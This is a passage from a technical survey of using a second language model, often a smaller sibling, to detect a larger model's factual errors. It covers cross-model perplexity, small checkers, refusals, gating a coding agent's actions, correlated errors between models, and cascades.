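| The larger is confident of a false year | 0.90 | 0.05 | 2.9 |
| The larger is guessing | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.7 |

The smaller model's probability is the same in the last three rows, so cross-model perplexity can't separate them. The gap separates the guess from the fact, but in the wrong direction, since an alarm set off by large gaps would flag the true year and pass the guess. A user who can see the larger model's probabilities can spot the guess without a second model. A second model is needed to catch the confident false year, but both models give that year the same probabilities they give a rare fact.

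### Small checkers on factual questions

A weaker checker can still improve detection. In the example about the song "Fool (If You Think It's Over)", Mixtral-8x7B, the weaker model, named the right singer every time, while Llama-3-70B usually named the wrong one.

Xue and colleagues tested how far a user should rely on such a checker. They sorted questions by the target's self-consistency and sent only those in the middle of the range to the checker, whose disagreement then decided the verdict. They varied the share of questions sent. With a checker stronger than the target, detection kept improving as the share grew. When Llama-2-13B checked Llama-3-70B, AUROC rose at first and then fell. (The two models come from the same developer but different generations, so they are near-siblings at best.)

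A likely reason is that the checker's verdict replaces the self-consistency score instead of adding to it. When the target's answers are ambiguous, even a checker with little relevant knowledge helps. As the share of questions sent to the checker grows, its verdicts also replace self-consistency scores that were already reliable, and its lack of knowledge starts to do more harm than good.

Hamidieh and colleagues compared Mistral-7B's answers with those of one other model at a time, varying the size of this checker. Even a checker with about 3 billion parameters, 0.43 times Mistral-7B's size, raised AUROC above that of self-consistency. On TriviaQA, larger checkers helped more. The study mainly used checkers from other developers, so the small one was probably not a sibling.

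They also did the reverse, keeping four checkers with 7 to 9 billion parameters fixed and testing Gemma 3 and Qwen2.5 models of increasing size on TriviaQA. None of the checkers came from the target's family. As the targets grew, their errors generally became harder to detect, both by self-consistency and by the score that includes the checkers' answers. The score with checkers still detected errors better than self-consistency at every target size, including Qwen2.5-32B, which has about four times as many parameters as each checker.

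Their main experiments, with five unrelated models of similar size, allow a rough comparison between checking a weaker model and checking a stronger one. Including the other models' answers raised AUROC by an average of about 0.09 for the least accurate model on each task, and by about half that for the most accurate. For the most accurate model, it lowered AUROC on four of the ten tasks. The individual changes are noisy, with only 100 questions per task, but the averages suggest that weaker checkers still help, though considerably less than stronger ones.

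A study of a different kind of detector suggests the same conclusion. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers that use a model's internal activations to spot invented names, dates and citations. They trained one for each of five models: Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.3-70B, Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-Small-24B. Only the two Llamas come from the same family. Claude 4 Sonnet supplied the labels by searching the web for each name or date.

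Each classifier can also check another model's text if its own model reads that text first. Its AUROC was then typically only 0.02 to 0.04 lower than on its own model's text. But every classifier did worse on text from larger models than on text from smaller ones. Obeso and colleagues suggest that larger models write true statements that a smaller detector lacks the knowledge to verify and so wrongly labels as fabricated.

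That is probably only part of the explanation, because the classifier built on the 70-billion-parameter Llama also did better on smaller models' text. Larger models' errors may be harder for any detector to spot. On TriviaQA, perplexity under the target's own probabilities, without a second model, had an AUROC of 0.90 for the 8-billion-parameter Llama and 0.81 for the 70-billion-parameter one. A small model checking a large one may therefore be limited both by gaps in its own knowledge and by errors that are harder to detect.

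### When one sibling says "I don't know"

Two models can also differ because one declines to answer. Developers train models to be more or less willing to guess, and a small model that declines whenever it lacks a fact will decline very often.

AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge by the firm Artificial Analysis, measures a model's willingness to guess with a "hallucination rate". This is the share of false answers among the questions that the model either answers falsely or declines to answer. Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* lists MiniCPM5-1B with the lowest rate, 1%, followed by G9v3-3B with 12% and G9v3-39A5B with 13%. Judging by their names, the last two are a small and a large model from one family. Their rates are almost identical, so siblings don't have to differ in their willingness to guess.

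Even at the same hallucination rate, the smaller sibling declines more questions because it answers fewer correctly. Suppose the larger model is right on 50% of the questions and the smaller on 20%, both invented figures. The larger, with a hallucination rate of 13%, gives false answers to 6.5% of the questions and declines 43.5%. The smaller, with a rate of 12%, gives false answers to 9.6% and declines 70.4%.

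The larger model thus answers 56.5% of the questions. The smaller one must decline at least 26.9% of all questions from within that group, or nearly half of those the larger model answers. If the program counts refusals as disagreement, it flags all of these answers, although 88% of the larger model's answers overall are right. If it ignores refusals, it leaves nearly half of the larger model's answers unchecked. *SAC3*'s test with Falcon-7B showed only the harm of ignoring refusals, because every answer from the target model was false.

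A checker that often declines to answer is more reliable when it does answer. The next table keeps the smaller model's accuracy at 20% and changes only how often it guesses.

| Hallucination rate | Right | False | Declined | Share of given answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 20% | 0.8% | 79.2% | 96% |
| 12% | 20% | 9.6% | 70.4% | 68% |
| 50% | 20% | 40% | 40% | 33% |

If the smaller model had a fabrication rate of 1%, it would rarely contradict the larger one, but a contradiction would be strong evidence against the larger model. At 50%, contradictions would be common, and most would be the smaller model's own inventions. A small model that refuses when unsure may therefore be a better check on a larger model than one that answers more readily, provided that the program treats refusals as missing evidence.

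Scoring the answer in a prefill doesn't avoid the problem, because a model that would have begun with "I don't know" gives a low probability to the first token of any actual answer, true or false. On a short answer, that token can dominate the perplexity. Refusals, unlike differences in wording, affect exactly those questions on which the smaller model lacks the fact.

### Predicting a coding agent's failed actions

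The most detailed test of a small model reading a much larger relative's output comes from programming. In *How to Speculate about Uncertainty in Agentic Coding?*, Grotov and Malykh (2026) used Qwen3-4B to monitor Qwen3-Coder-480B, a coding model from the same family with 120 times as many parameters. The larger model worked as an agent, meaning it solved each task in many steps. At each step it wrote out its reasoning and then an action, such as a command to run. They wanted to predict, before each action ran, whether it would produce an error.

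The method reverses the roles in speculative decoding, since the small model scores text that the large one has already written. It has four steps:

1. Run Qwen3-4B over the agent's last three steps, including the action it is about to take, in a single prefill.
2. At each token, record how improbable Qwen3-4B finds it, how far it falls below Qwen3-4B's own top choice, and how uncertain Qwen3-4B is (its entropy).
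3. Summarize each of these three measures with eight statistics, such as the average, the maximum and the change from start to end. Do this separately for the reasoning and the actions, which gives 48 numbers, and add the lengths of the two parts.
4. Feed the 50 numbers to a logistic regression, a simple statistical model fitted to past steps, which estimates the chance that the action will succeed.

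Grotov and Malykh tried Qwen3-4B as released and after further training to predict the agent's text in 10,000 recorded runs on real software problems from SWE-rebench. These runs contained about 327,000 actions, of which 84.7% ran without an error. The researchers then tested the method on unseen SWE-rebench runs and on two other benchmarks. SWE-Bench Verified has similar tasks, while DA-Code has data analysis tasks that use different tools. The table shows AUROC for predicting failed actions.

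| Source of the prediction | SWE-rebench | SWE-Bench Verified | DA-Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's stated confidence | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.59 |
| The agent's average log-probability for its latest output | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| A regression on the agent's own probabilities | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| Qwen3-4B as released | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| Qwen3-4B trained, reasoning and actions pooled | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
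| Qwen3-4B trained, reasoning and actions separate | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.77 |

Without further training, the small model was only slightly better than asking the agent how confident it was. With training, it beat the simple average of the agent's own log-probabilities, though not the regression that used those probabilities in more detail. The regression can't be used with many commercial models because their developers don't release the probabilities.

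The benefit of training is even clearer from the average squared error of the predicted chances. By this measure, predictions based on the untrained model were only 2% better than always predicting the average success rate, while those based on the trained model were 21.5% better.

Treating reasoning and actions separately added 5 points of AUROC on each benchmark. Before a failed action, Qwen3-4B's uncertainty was higher than usual for the agent's reasoning but lower than usual for the action itself, so the two effects cancel when both are averaged together. Even here, where the small model's surprise is informative, more surprise doesn't always mean more risk.

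Being from the same family made almost no difference, and training on the target's own runs mattered much more. The untrained Qwen3-4B scored 0.61 on the Qwen agent and 0.60 on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an unrelated commercial model. After training on the Qwen agent's runs, it scored 0.76 to 0.77 on that agent and 0.69 on Claude. After training on Claude's runs, it scored 0.69 on the Qwen agent and 0.76 on Claude. Grotov and Malykh attribute part of the gain to familiarity with programming work in general, which would explain why training on one agent helps with the other.

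They then used the trained model to screen the agent's actions. If the estimated chance of success fell below a threshold, the program blocked the action and prompted the agent to plan again.

| | SWE-Bench Verified | DA-Code |
|---|---|---|
| Share of actions that fail, without and with the gate | 21% and 15% | 14% and 6% |
| Tasks solved, without and with the gate | 49% and 44% | 64% and 63% |
| Change in tokens used per task | −14% | −19% |
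| Failing actions that the gate blocked | 72% | 69% |
| Working actions that the gate blocked | 14% | 16% |

The gate reduced errors and saved tokens, but it didn't help the agent solve more tasks, and on SWE-Bench Verified it led to fewer being solved. The last two rows help explain this. Of every 100 actions on SWE-Bench Verified, 21 would fail, and the gate blocks about 15 of them. It also blocks about 11 of the 79 that would work, so only 58% of the actions it blocks would have failed. On DA-Code, where failures are rarer, the figure is about 41%.

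Grotov and Malykh note that the agent can still fail the task after making a new plan and that some of the blocked actions would have succeeded. Blocking a command that would have failed also withholds an error message that could help the agent find its mistake. All the figures come from single runs, so the drop of 5 points could be partly due to chance.

The study tests whether failing code can be predicted, which is different from detecting false facts. A program can run without errors and still do the wrong thing, and a command can fail without any fabrication, for example because a file is missing. Programmers also run some tests expecting them to fail. The result does support the narrower conclusion that a small model can learn from many labeled examples what a large model's text looks like before a failure. For fabrication, the equivalent would be thousands of the target's answers marked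 true or false, and it isn't clear that the text of an invented birthday differs in any learnable way from that of a real one.

### Guarding faithfulness to a document

A small model has a better chance of checking a larger one when the answer doesn't have to come from its training. If the user supplies a document that contains the relevant fact, the smaller model only has to follow the document more closely than the larger one does. Larger models sometimes answer from their training data when a document conflicts with it.

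Chen, Wang and Hu (2026), in *SFAD*, trained Qwen3-1.7B for this task and used it to correct its sibling Qwen3-14B. They trained the small model on about 36,000 pairs of answers to prefer the answer that followed the document over one that contained an error, such as a swapped name, an altered number or a reversed relationship. Training it only to imitate faithful answers worked less well, because the model still relied heavily on its memory.

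During writing, the small model already drafts tokens for speculative decoding, so the program has both models' probabilities at each position. It measures how far the two sets of probabilities diverge, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). That number alone would raise too many alarms, since the siblings often differ over wording. The program therefore multiplies it by the smaller model's certainty:

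- certainty = (1 − H / ln V)²
- warning score = divergence × certainty

Here H is the entropy of the smaller model's next-token probabilities, and V is the number of tokens in the vocabulary. The certainty is 1 if the smaller model assigns all the probability to one token and 0 if it assigns every token the same probability.

In one example from the paper, the divergence was between 0.52 and 0.58 at several points where the models differed only in phrasing. The smaller model's certainty there was about 0.3, so the warning scores were 0.15 to 0.17, well below the threshold of 0.5. At a real conflict with the document, the divergence was 0.89 and the certainty was 0.97, giving a score of 0.86. The program then raised the larger model's scores for plausible tokens that the smaller model rated more highly.

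On questions where memory conflicted with the document, the larger model gave the tokens supported by the document an average probability of 18.7%. The corrections raised this to 62.5%. Ordinary speculative decoding left it at 18.9%, as expected of a method that doesn't change the larger model's probabilities. With the corrections, the share of exactly right answers rose from 54% to 85% on TriviaQA and from 42% to 52% on HotpotQA, while accuracy on school arithmetic barely changed.

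Chen and colleagues also varied the exponent in the certainty formula. An exponent of 1 gives the small model more influence when its certainty is low. With this setting, the program intervened at 31% of positions instead of 22%, and the faithfulness score fell slightly, from 85.2 to 83.7. An exponent of 4 cut interventions to 9% and faithfulness to 78.5. Weighting disagreement by the checker's certainty therefore involves a trade-off, although these tests measured the quality of the corrected text and not how many of the flagged tokens were false.

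The same weighting doesn't reliably prevent false alarms from ignorance. A smaller model that lacks a fact ought to be unsure, but the formula compares its uncertainty with the largest possible uncertainty over the whole vocabulary, which is a very lenient standard. With 150,000 tokens, an even choice among about 220 of them still gets a certainty of 0.3. Suppose the larger model is sure of the right year, and the smaller one, with no document to consult, spreads its probability evenly over ten wrong years. The smaller model's certainty is still 0.65, and the divergence is 1 because the two models' probabilities don't overlap. The resulting warning score of 0.65 is above the threshold, so the program would push the larger model away from a true answer and towards a guess. A stricter formula would prevent this false alarm, but not one caused by a smaller model that is confident of a single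 wrong year.

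## Is a sibling a worse checker than an unrelated model?

A sibling is convenient as a checker because it usually has the same tokenizer as the target, but it may also have learned the same falsehoods. Siblings train on largely the same text, so both can learn a false claim that is common in it. Distillation passes on falsehoods more directly, because the student learns to imitate its teacher's false answers along with the true ones. If the target and the checker give the same false answer, comparing them cannot reveal it.

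Studies of shared errors support part of this argument, finding that models from one developer tend to repeat each other's wrong answers more often than unrelated models do. But few experiments have tried both kinds of checker on the same target. In those, the sibling did about as well as the unrelated model, and sometimes better. The checker's ability usually mattered more than whether it was a sibling.

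### How often two models give the same wrong answer

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) collected multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards. The one run by the model-sharing site Hugging Face had 349 models and 12,032 questions, and Stanford's HELM had 71 models and 14,042 questions. For each pair of models, they counted how often the wrong answers matched on questions both models got wrong.

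On the Hugging Face questions, most of which have ten options, the wrong answers matched 42% of the time on average, compared with 13% for random guesses. On HELM, where every question has four options, they matched 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guesses. The researchers then used a regression to estimate how much various features of a pair add to this rate.

| | Hugging Face | HELM |
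|---|---|---|
| Average models from different developers | 40% | 60% |
| Same developer | +6.6 points | +2.2 points |
| Same base architecture | +7.6 points | no data |
| Both models one standard deviation more accurate | +5.0 points | +13.6 points |
| One standard deviation more difference in size | −2 points | no data |

Siblings usually share a developer and an architecture, so their predicted rate on Hugging Face is about 54%, minus a little for the difference in size. In the earlier worked example, raising that rate from 40% to 54% would lower the check's recall from 68% to 57% for the larger model and from 87% to 83% for the smaller one.

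The regression may exaggerate the effect for siblings of different sizes. The Hugging Face leaderboard includes models fine-tuned from other models, and two versions of one base model have more in common than two sizes in a family. The regression also explains only about a third of the variation between pairs on Hugging Face.

Using a model from a different developer removes only some of the overlap in wrong answers. More accurate models share more wrong answers even when they come from different developers, and on HELM accuracy had a much larger effect than a common developer. A different brand name also doesn't guarantee that two models are unrelated. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same wrong answer to 99.9% of the questions that both missed, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

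Bradley (2024), in *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds*, found similar patterns among 37 models on MMLU-Pro. Every pair shared more wrong answers than chance would explain. When a program grouped the models by their shared errors, the Llama models mostly ended up together, with the smaller and larger ones in separate subgroups, and Anthropic's models formed a group of their own. Llama-3-70B-Instruct was an exception, with errors unlike those of any other model, although neither its successor nor the version without instruction training stood out.

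### Why an accurate checker can share more errors and still miss fewer

The link between accuracy and shared errors is not necessarily a reason to avoid a strong checker, because the matching rate covers only questions that both models get wrong, and a strong checker gets fewer questions wrong.

Suppose a target model gives 30 false answers. A weak checker is wrong on 20 of those questions and repeats the target's answer on 40% of those 20, so 8 errors go undetected. A stronger checker is wrong on only 10 of the questions but repeats the target's answer on 60% of those 10, so 6 errors go undetected. The stronger checker catches more errors, even though its mistakes match the target's more often.

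Kim and colleagues also calculated the matches as a share of the questions that at least one of the two models got wrong. For average unrelated models on Hugging Face, the figure was 24%. It was about 2 points higher if both models were one standard deviation more accurate, and about 16 points higher if they had the same developer and architecture. On this measure, which is closer to what matters for a disagreement check, family is much more important than accuracy.

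### How multiple-choice tests inflate the overlap

Part of the overlap comes from the answer options. Bradley took nine questions from a reading test, removed the passages needed to answer them, and put each to GPT-4o 1,200 times with the options in random order. On three questions, the model chose the same wrong answer over 99% of the time. Bradley then removed the questions too and asked the model to pick from the options alone. Its choices were still very uneven, and on some items its most frequent choice stayed the same. A model can therefore favor a wrong option without having a false belief about the question, and another model may favor the same one.

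The order of the options matters too. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) shuffled the options of 48 questions from GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each. GPT-4.1 mini's accuracy fell from 50% to 29%, though the sample is small and the margins of error overlap. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini both picked option D only about 15% of the time, whatever it contained. Two models that share this habit would sometimes agree for that reason alone.

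Some answers counted as shared errors are correct. On each of seven questions in Bradley's data, at least 36 of the 37 models gave the same answer, which was marked wrong. For six of the seven, the answer key was wrong or more than one option was correct.

Models should share fewer errors when they write their own answers, since no list of options steers them toward the same mistake. Li's results on rare facts support this for independently trained models, but not for models that share parameters. Siblings made by pruning start with their parent's parameters, so they may be riskier checkers than siblings trained separately.

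### Agreement as evidence of truth

When two models agree, the probability that their answer is true depends on how often both are right and how often they make the same mistake. Agreement is therefore less trustworthy on hard questions.

Ding studied this using 265,000 answers from the GPT-4.1 family, which 53 people on a graduate course had collected by asking each question 50 times. GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time on 77% of the GPQA questions, and that answer was wrong on 48% of those questions. GPT-4.1 mini was that consistent on fewer of the GPQA questions (62%), but its answer was wrong on only 36% of them.

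For all three sizes of GPT-4.1, consistency correlated more strongly with correctness on AIME than on GPQA. For GPT-4.1 mini, the correlation was 0.52 on AIME and 0.35 on GPQA. AIME is a mathematics competition in which every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so wrong answers have more room to differ.

Agreement between models from different developers was not much safer. Ding compared GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 of the GPQA questions. The last column shows the rate expected by chance, given how often each model picks each option when it is wrong.

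| Compared with GPT-4.1 | Both wrong | Same wrong answer | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15 | 10 (67%) | 31% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 14 | 10 (71%) | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12 | 6 (50%) | 27% |

The result for Opus could be due to chance. GPT-4.1 agreed with each Claude model on between 22 and 29 of the 46 questions, and 6 to 10 of those shared answers were wrong. So even when unrelated models agreed, they were wrong somewhere between 21% and 45% of the time. Some of these questions may have faulty answer keys, and GPQA was hard for these models, which are now well behind the leading ones.

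On a few questions in the same data, more than one size of GPT-4.1 gave the same wrong answer in all 50 attempts. Ding doesn't report how often these siblings matched overall, so we can't tell whether they were worse checkers than the pairs from different developers.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, make a more direct comparison, using newer models. They had models judge which of two responses was better. Six were strong commercial models (three of Google's Gemini models, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5), and five were open models with up to 9 billion parameters. They then measured the correlation between two judges' errors, which is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if the judges always err together.

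The average correlation was 0.40 among the Gemini models and 0.42 between strong models from different developers, so a common developer made no visible difference. It was 0.07 between a strong model and a small open one. The researchers suggest that models of similar ability share more errors, but they didn't test the cause.

They also convert the average correlation ρ into an effective number of independent judges:

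effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Two judges with a correlation of 0.40 are equivalent to 2/1.40 = 1.43 independent judges, and two with a correlation of 0.07 are equivalent to 1.87. In the main test, the five small models, each used with two prompts, gave ten judges with a correlation of 0.21, equivalent to only 3.5 independent judges.

More independence doesn't always lead to better decisions. Adding the five small judges to the six strong ones doubled the effective number from 1.9 to 3.8, but raised majority-vote accuracy only from 90% to 91.5%. GPT, Claude and Grok alone reached 93.3%, with an effective number of 1.4. A checker that errs independently because it is much weaker than the target may add little.

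Two other results suggest caution about relying on one developer. Kim and colleagues graded each HELM model by whether its answers matched those of a single judge model. The judges overrated models less accurate than themselves because they counted shared errors as correct. In some cases, the overrating was especially large for models from the judge's own developer. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), four models judged whether medical answers expressed appropriate uncertainty, and all four were more lenient than the stricter clinician. Leaving out the judge from the tested model's own developer seemed to work better than a majority vote, but that comparison used only 50 answers, and the paper presents this result as a hypothesis for a larger study.

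### Misconceptions and invented things

Popular misconceptions are all over the web, so another developer's model was probably trained on them too. In experiments by Hamidieh and colleagues, comparing answers from unrelated models barely beat guessing on TruthfulQA, which tests for such misconceptions. Replacing a sibling with an unrelated checker is therefore unlikely to help much with these errors.

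Questions about things that don't exist are different, because neither model can have learned a true answer. The check then works only if one model declines to answer or the two invent different things. Two models can invent different answers to an open question, such as Mayne's about the year of the landing on Mars. But if asked whether that landing took place before 1990, two models that accepted the premise could easily agree. Mayne describes only DaVinci's answers, so the example doesn't show whether siblings accept the same false premises more often than unrelated models do.

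### Predicting shared errors from how models write

A user choosing a checker would like to know in advance which errors it shares with the target. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, tried to predict this from the models' writing. They had 38 models answer 100 open-ended prompts 50 times each and used a file compressor to measure how different any two models' answers were. If two texts contain the same patterns, compressing them together saves space. With C as the size after compression, the distance between texts x and y is

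distance = (C(xy) − min(C(x), C(y))) / max(C(x), C(y)).

Suppose two answers compress to 100 and 120 bytes separately and to 150 bytes together. The distance between them is (150 − 100)/120 = 0.42. If they shared no patterns, they would compress to 220 bytes together and the distance would be 1.

This distance also reflects how often each character occurs, which has little to do with how a model composes its answers. To remove that effect, Tieman and Markou scrambled every answer, measured the distances again, and used the part of the original distance that the scrambled distances didn't account for.

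They then tested all 703 pairs on ten benchmarks, including TruthfulQA. Their measure of shared errors, which is 0 at the level expected by chance and 1 at its maximum, averaged 0.167 for the pairs that wrote most alike and 0.086 for those that wrote most differently. Similarity in the answers' meaning made almost no difference on its own. After adjusting for the models' accuracy and for similarity of meaning, the correlation between difference in writing and shared errors was modest (−0.22) but negative on all ten benchmarks.

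This result is a reason for caution about siblings, which probably write more alike than unrelated models do. But similar writing also helps with cross-model perplexity, which depends on the target's exact words. A checker that would have phrased a true answer the same way is less likely to flag it as false. A sibling could therefore miss more errors but raise fewer false alarms. Only three of the 703 pairs were siblings, and Tieman and Markou didn't test whether choosing a model that writes differently improves error detection.

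### Errors that the target repeats

A second model is most useful for catching self-consistent errors, which asking the target again can't expose. Tan and colleagues counted these errors in five sizes of Qwen2.5, from 3 to 72 billion parameters, and four sizes of Llama 3, from 1 to 70 billion. They used trivia questions from TriviaQA and science questions from SciQ. Larger models made far fewer errors that varied from one attempt to the next, but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more. Self-consistent errors therefore made up a larger share of the larger models' mistakes. The researchers sampled at a temperature of 0.5, and some of these errors might have varied at a higher temperature.

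Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 on the errors that varied, across four target models and both datasets. On self-consistent errors, it scored between 0.36 and 0.54.

An unrelated model rarely repeats these errors. Tan and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. Kim and colleagues found much higher rates, 42% and 60%, but they counted only questions that both models got wrong. Tan and colleagues also used questions without answer options, and they counted an error as shared only if Llama repeated it in every sample.

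The 9.6% figure shows that a larger, unrelated model can contradict most of these errors. Tan and colleagues don't report the same figure for a sibling such as Qwen2.5-72B, so it doesn't show whether a sibling would do worse.

They did compare siblings with unrelated models as checkers, but with a method that uses the models' internal activations instead of their answers. The target and the checker each read the question and the target's answer. For each model, a small network, trained on answers marked right or wrong, predicts from the activations at the last token whether the answer is false. The final score combines the two predictions:

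score = (1 − λ) × prediction from the target + λ × prediction from the checker.

The target in this test was Qwen2.5-7B, and the false answers were all self-consistent errors on SciQ. The target's own activations gave an AUROC of 0.825.

| Checker | Relation to the target | Checker alone | Combined | Best λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | Sibling | 0.813 | 0.836 | 0.25 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Unrelated | 0.813 | 0.845 | 0.50 |
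| Qwen2.5-72B | Sibling | 0.869 | 0.869 | 1.00 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Unrelated | 0.874 | 0.879 | 0.85 |

When the predictions were combined, the unrelated checker scored about 0.01 higher than the sibling at both sizes. Using a large checker instead of a small one added about 0.03 in either family. A large sibling should therefore be a better choice than a small unrelated model.

The two small checkers did equally well alone, but the unrelated one added more to the target's own prediction. This suggests that it supplied more information that the target lacked, as the case against siblings predicts. But the difference is small and comes from one target and one dataset. Llama-3.1-70B also graded the target's answers, which could have made it look better as a checker. That risk seems slight, because it graded by comparing each answer with a reference answer, and people who reviewed 300 of its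 grades disagreed with only one.

The study's main experiment also happens to include a sibling pair. Tan and colleagues used Qwen2.5-14B to check the other three targets, which were its sibling Qwen2.5-7B and two unrelated models. They used Llama-3.1-70B to check Qwen2.5-14B. The table shows AUROC on self-consistent errors, averaged over both datasets. Each average includes networks tested on the dataset they were trained on and networks tested on the other dataset.

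| Target | Checker | Relation | Target alone | With checker | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B | Sibling | 0.802 | 0.860 | 0.057 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-14B | Unrelated | 0.763 | 0.836 | 0.073 |
| Mistral-12B | Qwen2.5-14B | Unrelated | 0.765 | 0.834 | 0.070 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Llama-3.1-70B | Unrelated | 0.782 | 0.853 | 0.071 |

The sibling pair gained the least, again by a margin of about 0.01. But Qwen2.5-7B's errors were also the easiest to detect without a checker, which left less room for improvement.

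### Siblings and unrelated models on the same targets

Experiments on disagreement itself are more relevant, but those by Xue and colleagues don't settle the question. Their targets included Llama-2-13B, and its checkers included its sibling Llama-2-70B and the equally large Llama-3-70B from the next generation. They plot the results for each pair without giving numbers, but they report that Llama-3-70B was consistently the best checker when it could check most of the questions. It may have done best because it was more capable, but greater independence could also have helped, since its errors were unlike any other model's in Bradley's analysis.

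Gorbett and Jana provide the fairest comparison, although they didn't set out to make it. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B each checked both Qwen2.5-0.5B and Llama-1B, so each small model had a sibling checker and an unrelated checker of similar size. The table shows AUROC for cross-model perplexity and for testing whether the two models' written answers match.

| Benchmark and target | Accuracy of sibling and unrelated checker | Perplexity: sibling | Perplexity: unrelated | Matching: sibling | Matching: unrelated |
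|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, Qwen2.5-0.5B | 72%, 62% | 0.841 | 0.749 | 0.843 | 0.784 |
| MMLU, Llama-1B | 62%, 72% | 0.817 | 0.786 | 0.748 | 0.821 |
| TriviaQA with documents, Qwen2.5-0.5B | 65%, 43% | 0.816 | 0.616 | 0.775 | not reported |
| TriviaQA without documents, Qwen2.5-0.5B | 59%, 67% | 0.793 | 0.776 | 0.833 | 0.802 |
| TriviaQA without documents, Llama-1B | 67%, 59% | 0.938 | 0.738 | 0.845 | 0.839 |
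| GSM8K, Qwen2.5-0.5B | 90%, 61% | 0.664 | 0.644 | 0.970 | 0.910 |
| GSM8K, Llama-1B | 61%, 90% | 0.653 | 0.652 | 0.875 | 0.985 |

The sibling was the better checker by perplexity in all seven comparisons, with an average lead of 0.08. In four of them, it was also the more accurate checker, which could explain its lead. In the other three, it was less accurate but still led by 0.031, 0.017 and 0.001, the last of which could easily be chance.

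When the program compared written answers, the sibling did better in four of the six comparisons but no longer had an average lead. On MMLU and GSM8K, Qwen2.5-7B, the more accurate checker, always did better, whether or not it was the target's sibling.

Each checker is a sibling of one target and unrelated to the other, so averaging the sibling's lead over the unrelated checker across both targets largely cancels the difference in the checkers' accuracy.

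| Benchmark | Sibling's average lead by perplexity | Sibling's average lead by matching |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | +0.062 | −0.007 |
| TriviaQA without documents | +0.109 | +0.019 |
| GSM8K | +0.011 | −0.025 |

When the program matches answers, siblings do slightly worse than unrelated models on MMLU and GSM8K and slightly better on TriviaQA. If siblings missed many more errors because they shared them, they should do clearly worse. Their larger leads by perplexity may come from shared phrasing, since a sibling is more likely to assign high probability to the target's way of writing a true answer. Even a one-letter answer can vary in form, for example in whether a space comes before the letter. Shared phrasing could also explain the small lead on TriviaQA, where the program compared the answers as text.

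Phrasing may not fully explain the sibling's advantage, because the sibling also did better in five of the seven comparisons on cross-model entropy, which depends less on the target's exact words. Most of its average lead on that measure came from Qwen2.5-0.5B on the two versions of TriviaQA, where Llama-3-8B was a particularly poor checker.

Gorbett and Jana stress the value of diversity. On MMLU, perplexity worked about equally well whether the checker was much more accurate than the target or only slightly. The best result, 0.896, came from two unrelated models of the same size, with Qwen2.5-7B checking OLMo-7B. They conclude that different training matters more there than a difference in ability. But the six pairs of unrelated, same-sized models ranged from 0.584 to 0.896 on MMLU and averaged 0.743, while the two sibling pairs scored 0.841 and 0.817. These results show that sibling pairs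 can score well and that unrelated training doesn't guarantee a good score, but they don't prove that siblings are better, because the two groups involve different targets.

These results suggest that a larger sibling is a better checker than an unrelated model of similar size and accuracy when the check uses only a prefill, but that the more accurate checker is better, whatever its family, when the check compares written answers. Both siblings in these tests were at least eight times as large as their targets. In a regression by Kim and colleagues, models closer in size tended to share more wrong answers, so a sibling only two or three times as large as its target could compare less well with an unrelated checker.

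## When should the second model be called?

Calling a larger model for every question is expensive, so many systems use a cascade, in which a small model answers first and a larger one takes over only some of the questions. A cascade has three steps:

1. The small model answers the question.
2. A rule scores that answer, or the question itself, and compares the score with a threshold.
3. If the score is good enough, the program returns the small model's answer. Otherwise it puts the question to the larger model and returns that model's answer instead.

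Adding more than two models to a cascade helps little. In *Is Escalation Worth It?*, Bouchard (2026) built cascades from a pool of eight models, mostly from different developers. At the same budget, the best cascade of up to two models beat the best single model by 2.1 to 8.2 points of accuracy, depending on the benchmark and the rule. Allowing more models brought no improvement in 118 of 135 comparisons and never added more than 0.43 points.

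### Four kinds of rule

| Rule | What it uses | Work for the larger model before the decision |
|---|---|---|
| The small model's confidence | Its token probabilities, or how far its repeated answers agree | None |
| Agreement among small models | Whether several small models give the same answer | None |
| A trained router | Usually the question alone | None |
| Disagreement with the larger model | The larger model's probabilities for the small model's answer | One prefill |

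Confidence takes the least extra computation, because the small model computes its token probabilities anyway. Some of the scores that Bouchard tested average over the whole answer, while others use only its least certain token. Neither type is always better. On SimpleQA, a cascade using average entropy gained 8.2 points and one using the least probable token gained 7.1, but on TriviaQA average entropy gained 5.7 and the least probable token 6.5. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) applies such scores while the small model is still writing, so the program can stop a failing answer partway and pass the question to the second model.

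Two early systems, both from 2023, judged the finished answer in other ways. FrugalGPT queried one model after another until a trained scorer rated an answer as reliable. AutoMix had the small model check its own answer before either keeping that answer or passing the question on.

*Agreement-Based Cascading for Efficient Inference* (2024) runs several existing small models and moves to a tier of larger models if their answers don't match. It needs no training. *Semantic Agreement Enables Efficient Open-Ended LLM Cascades* (2025) extends the idea to free text by comparing the meanings of the answers. Both methods keep a false answer if the small models agree on it.

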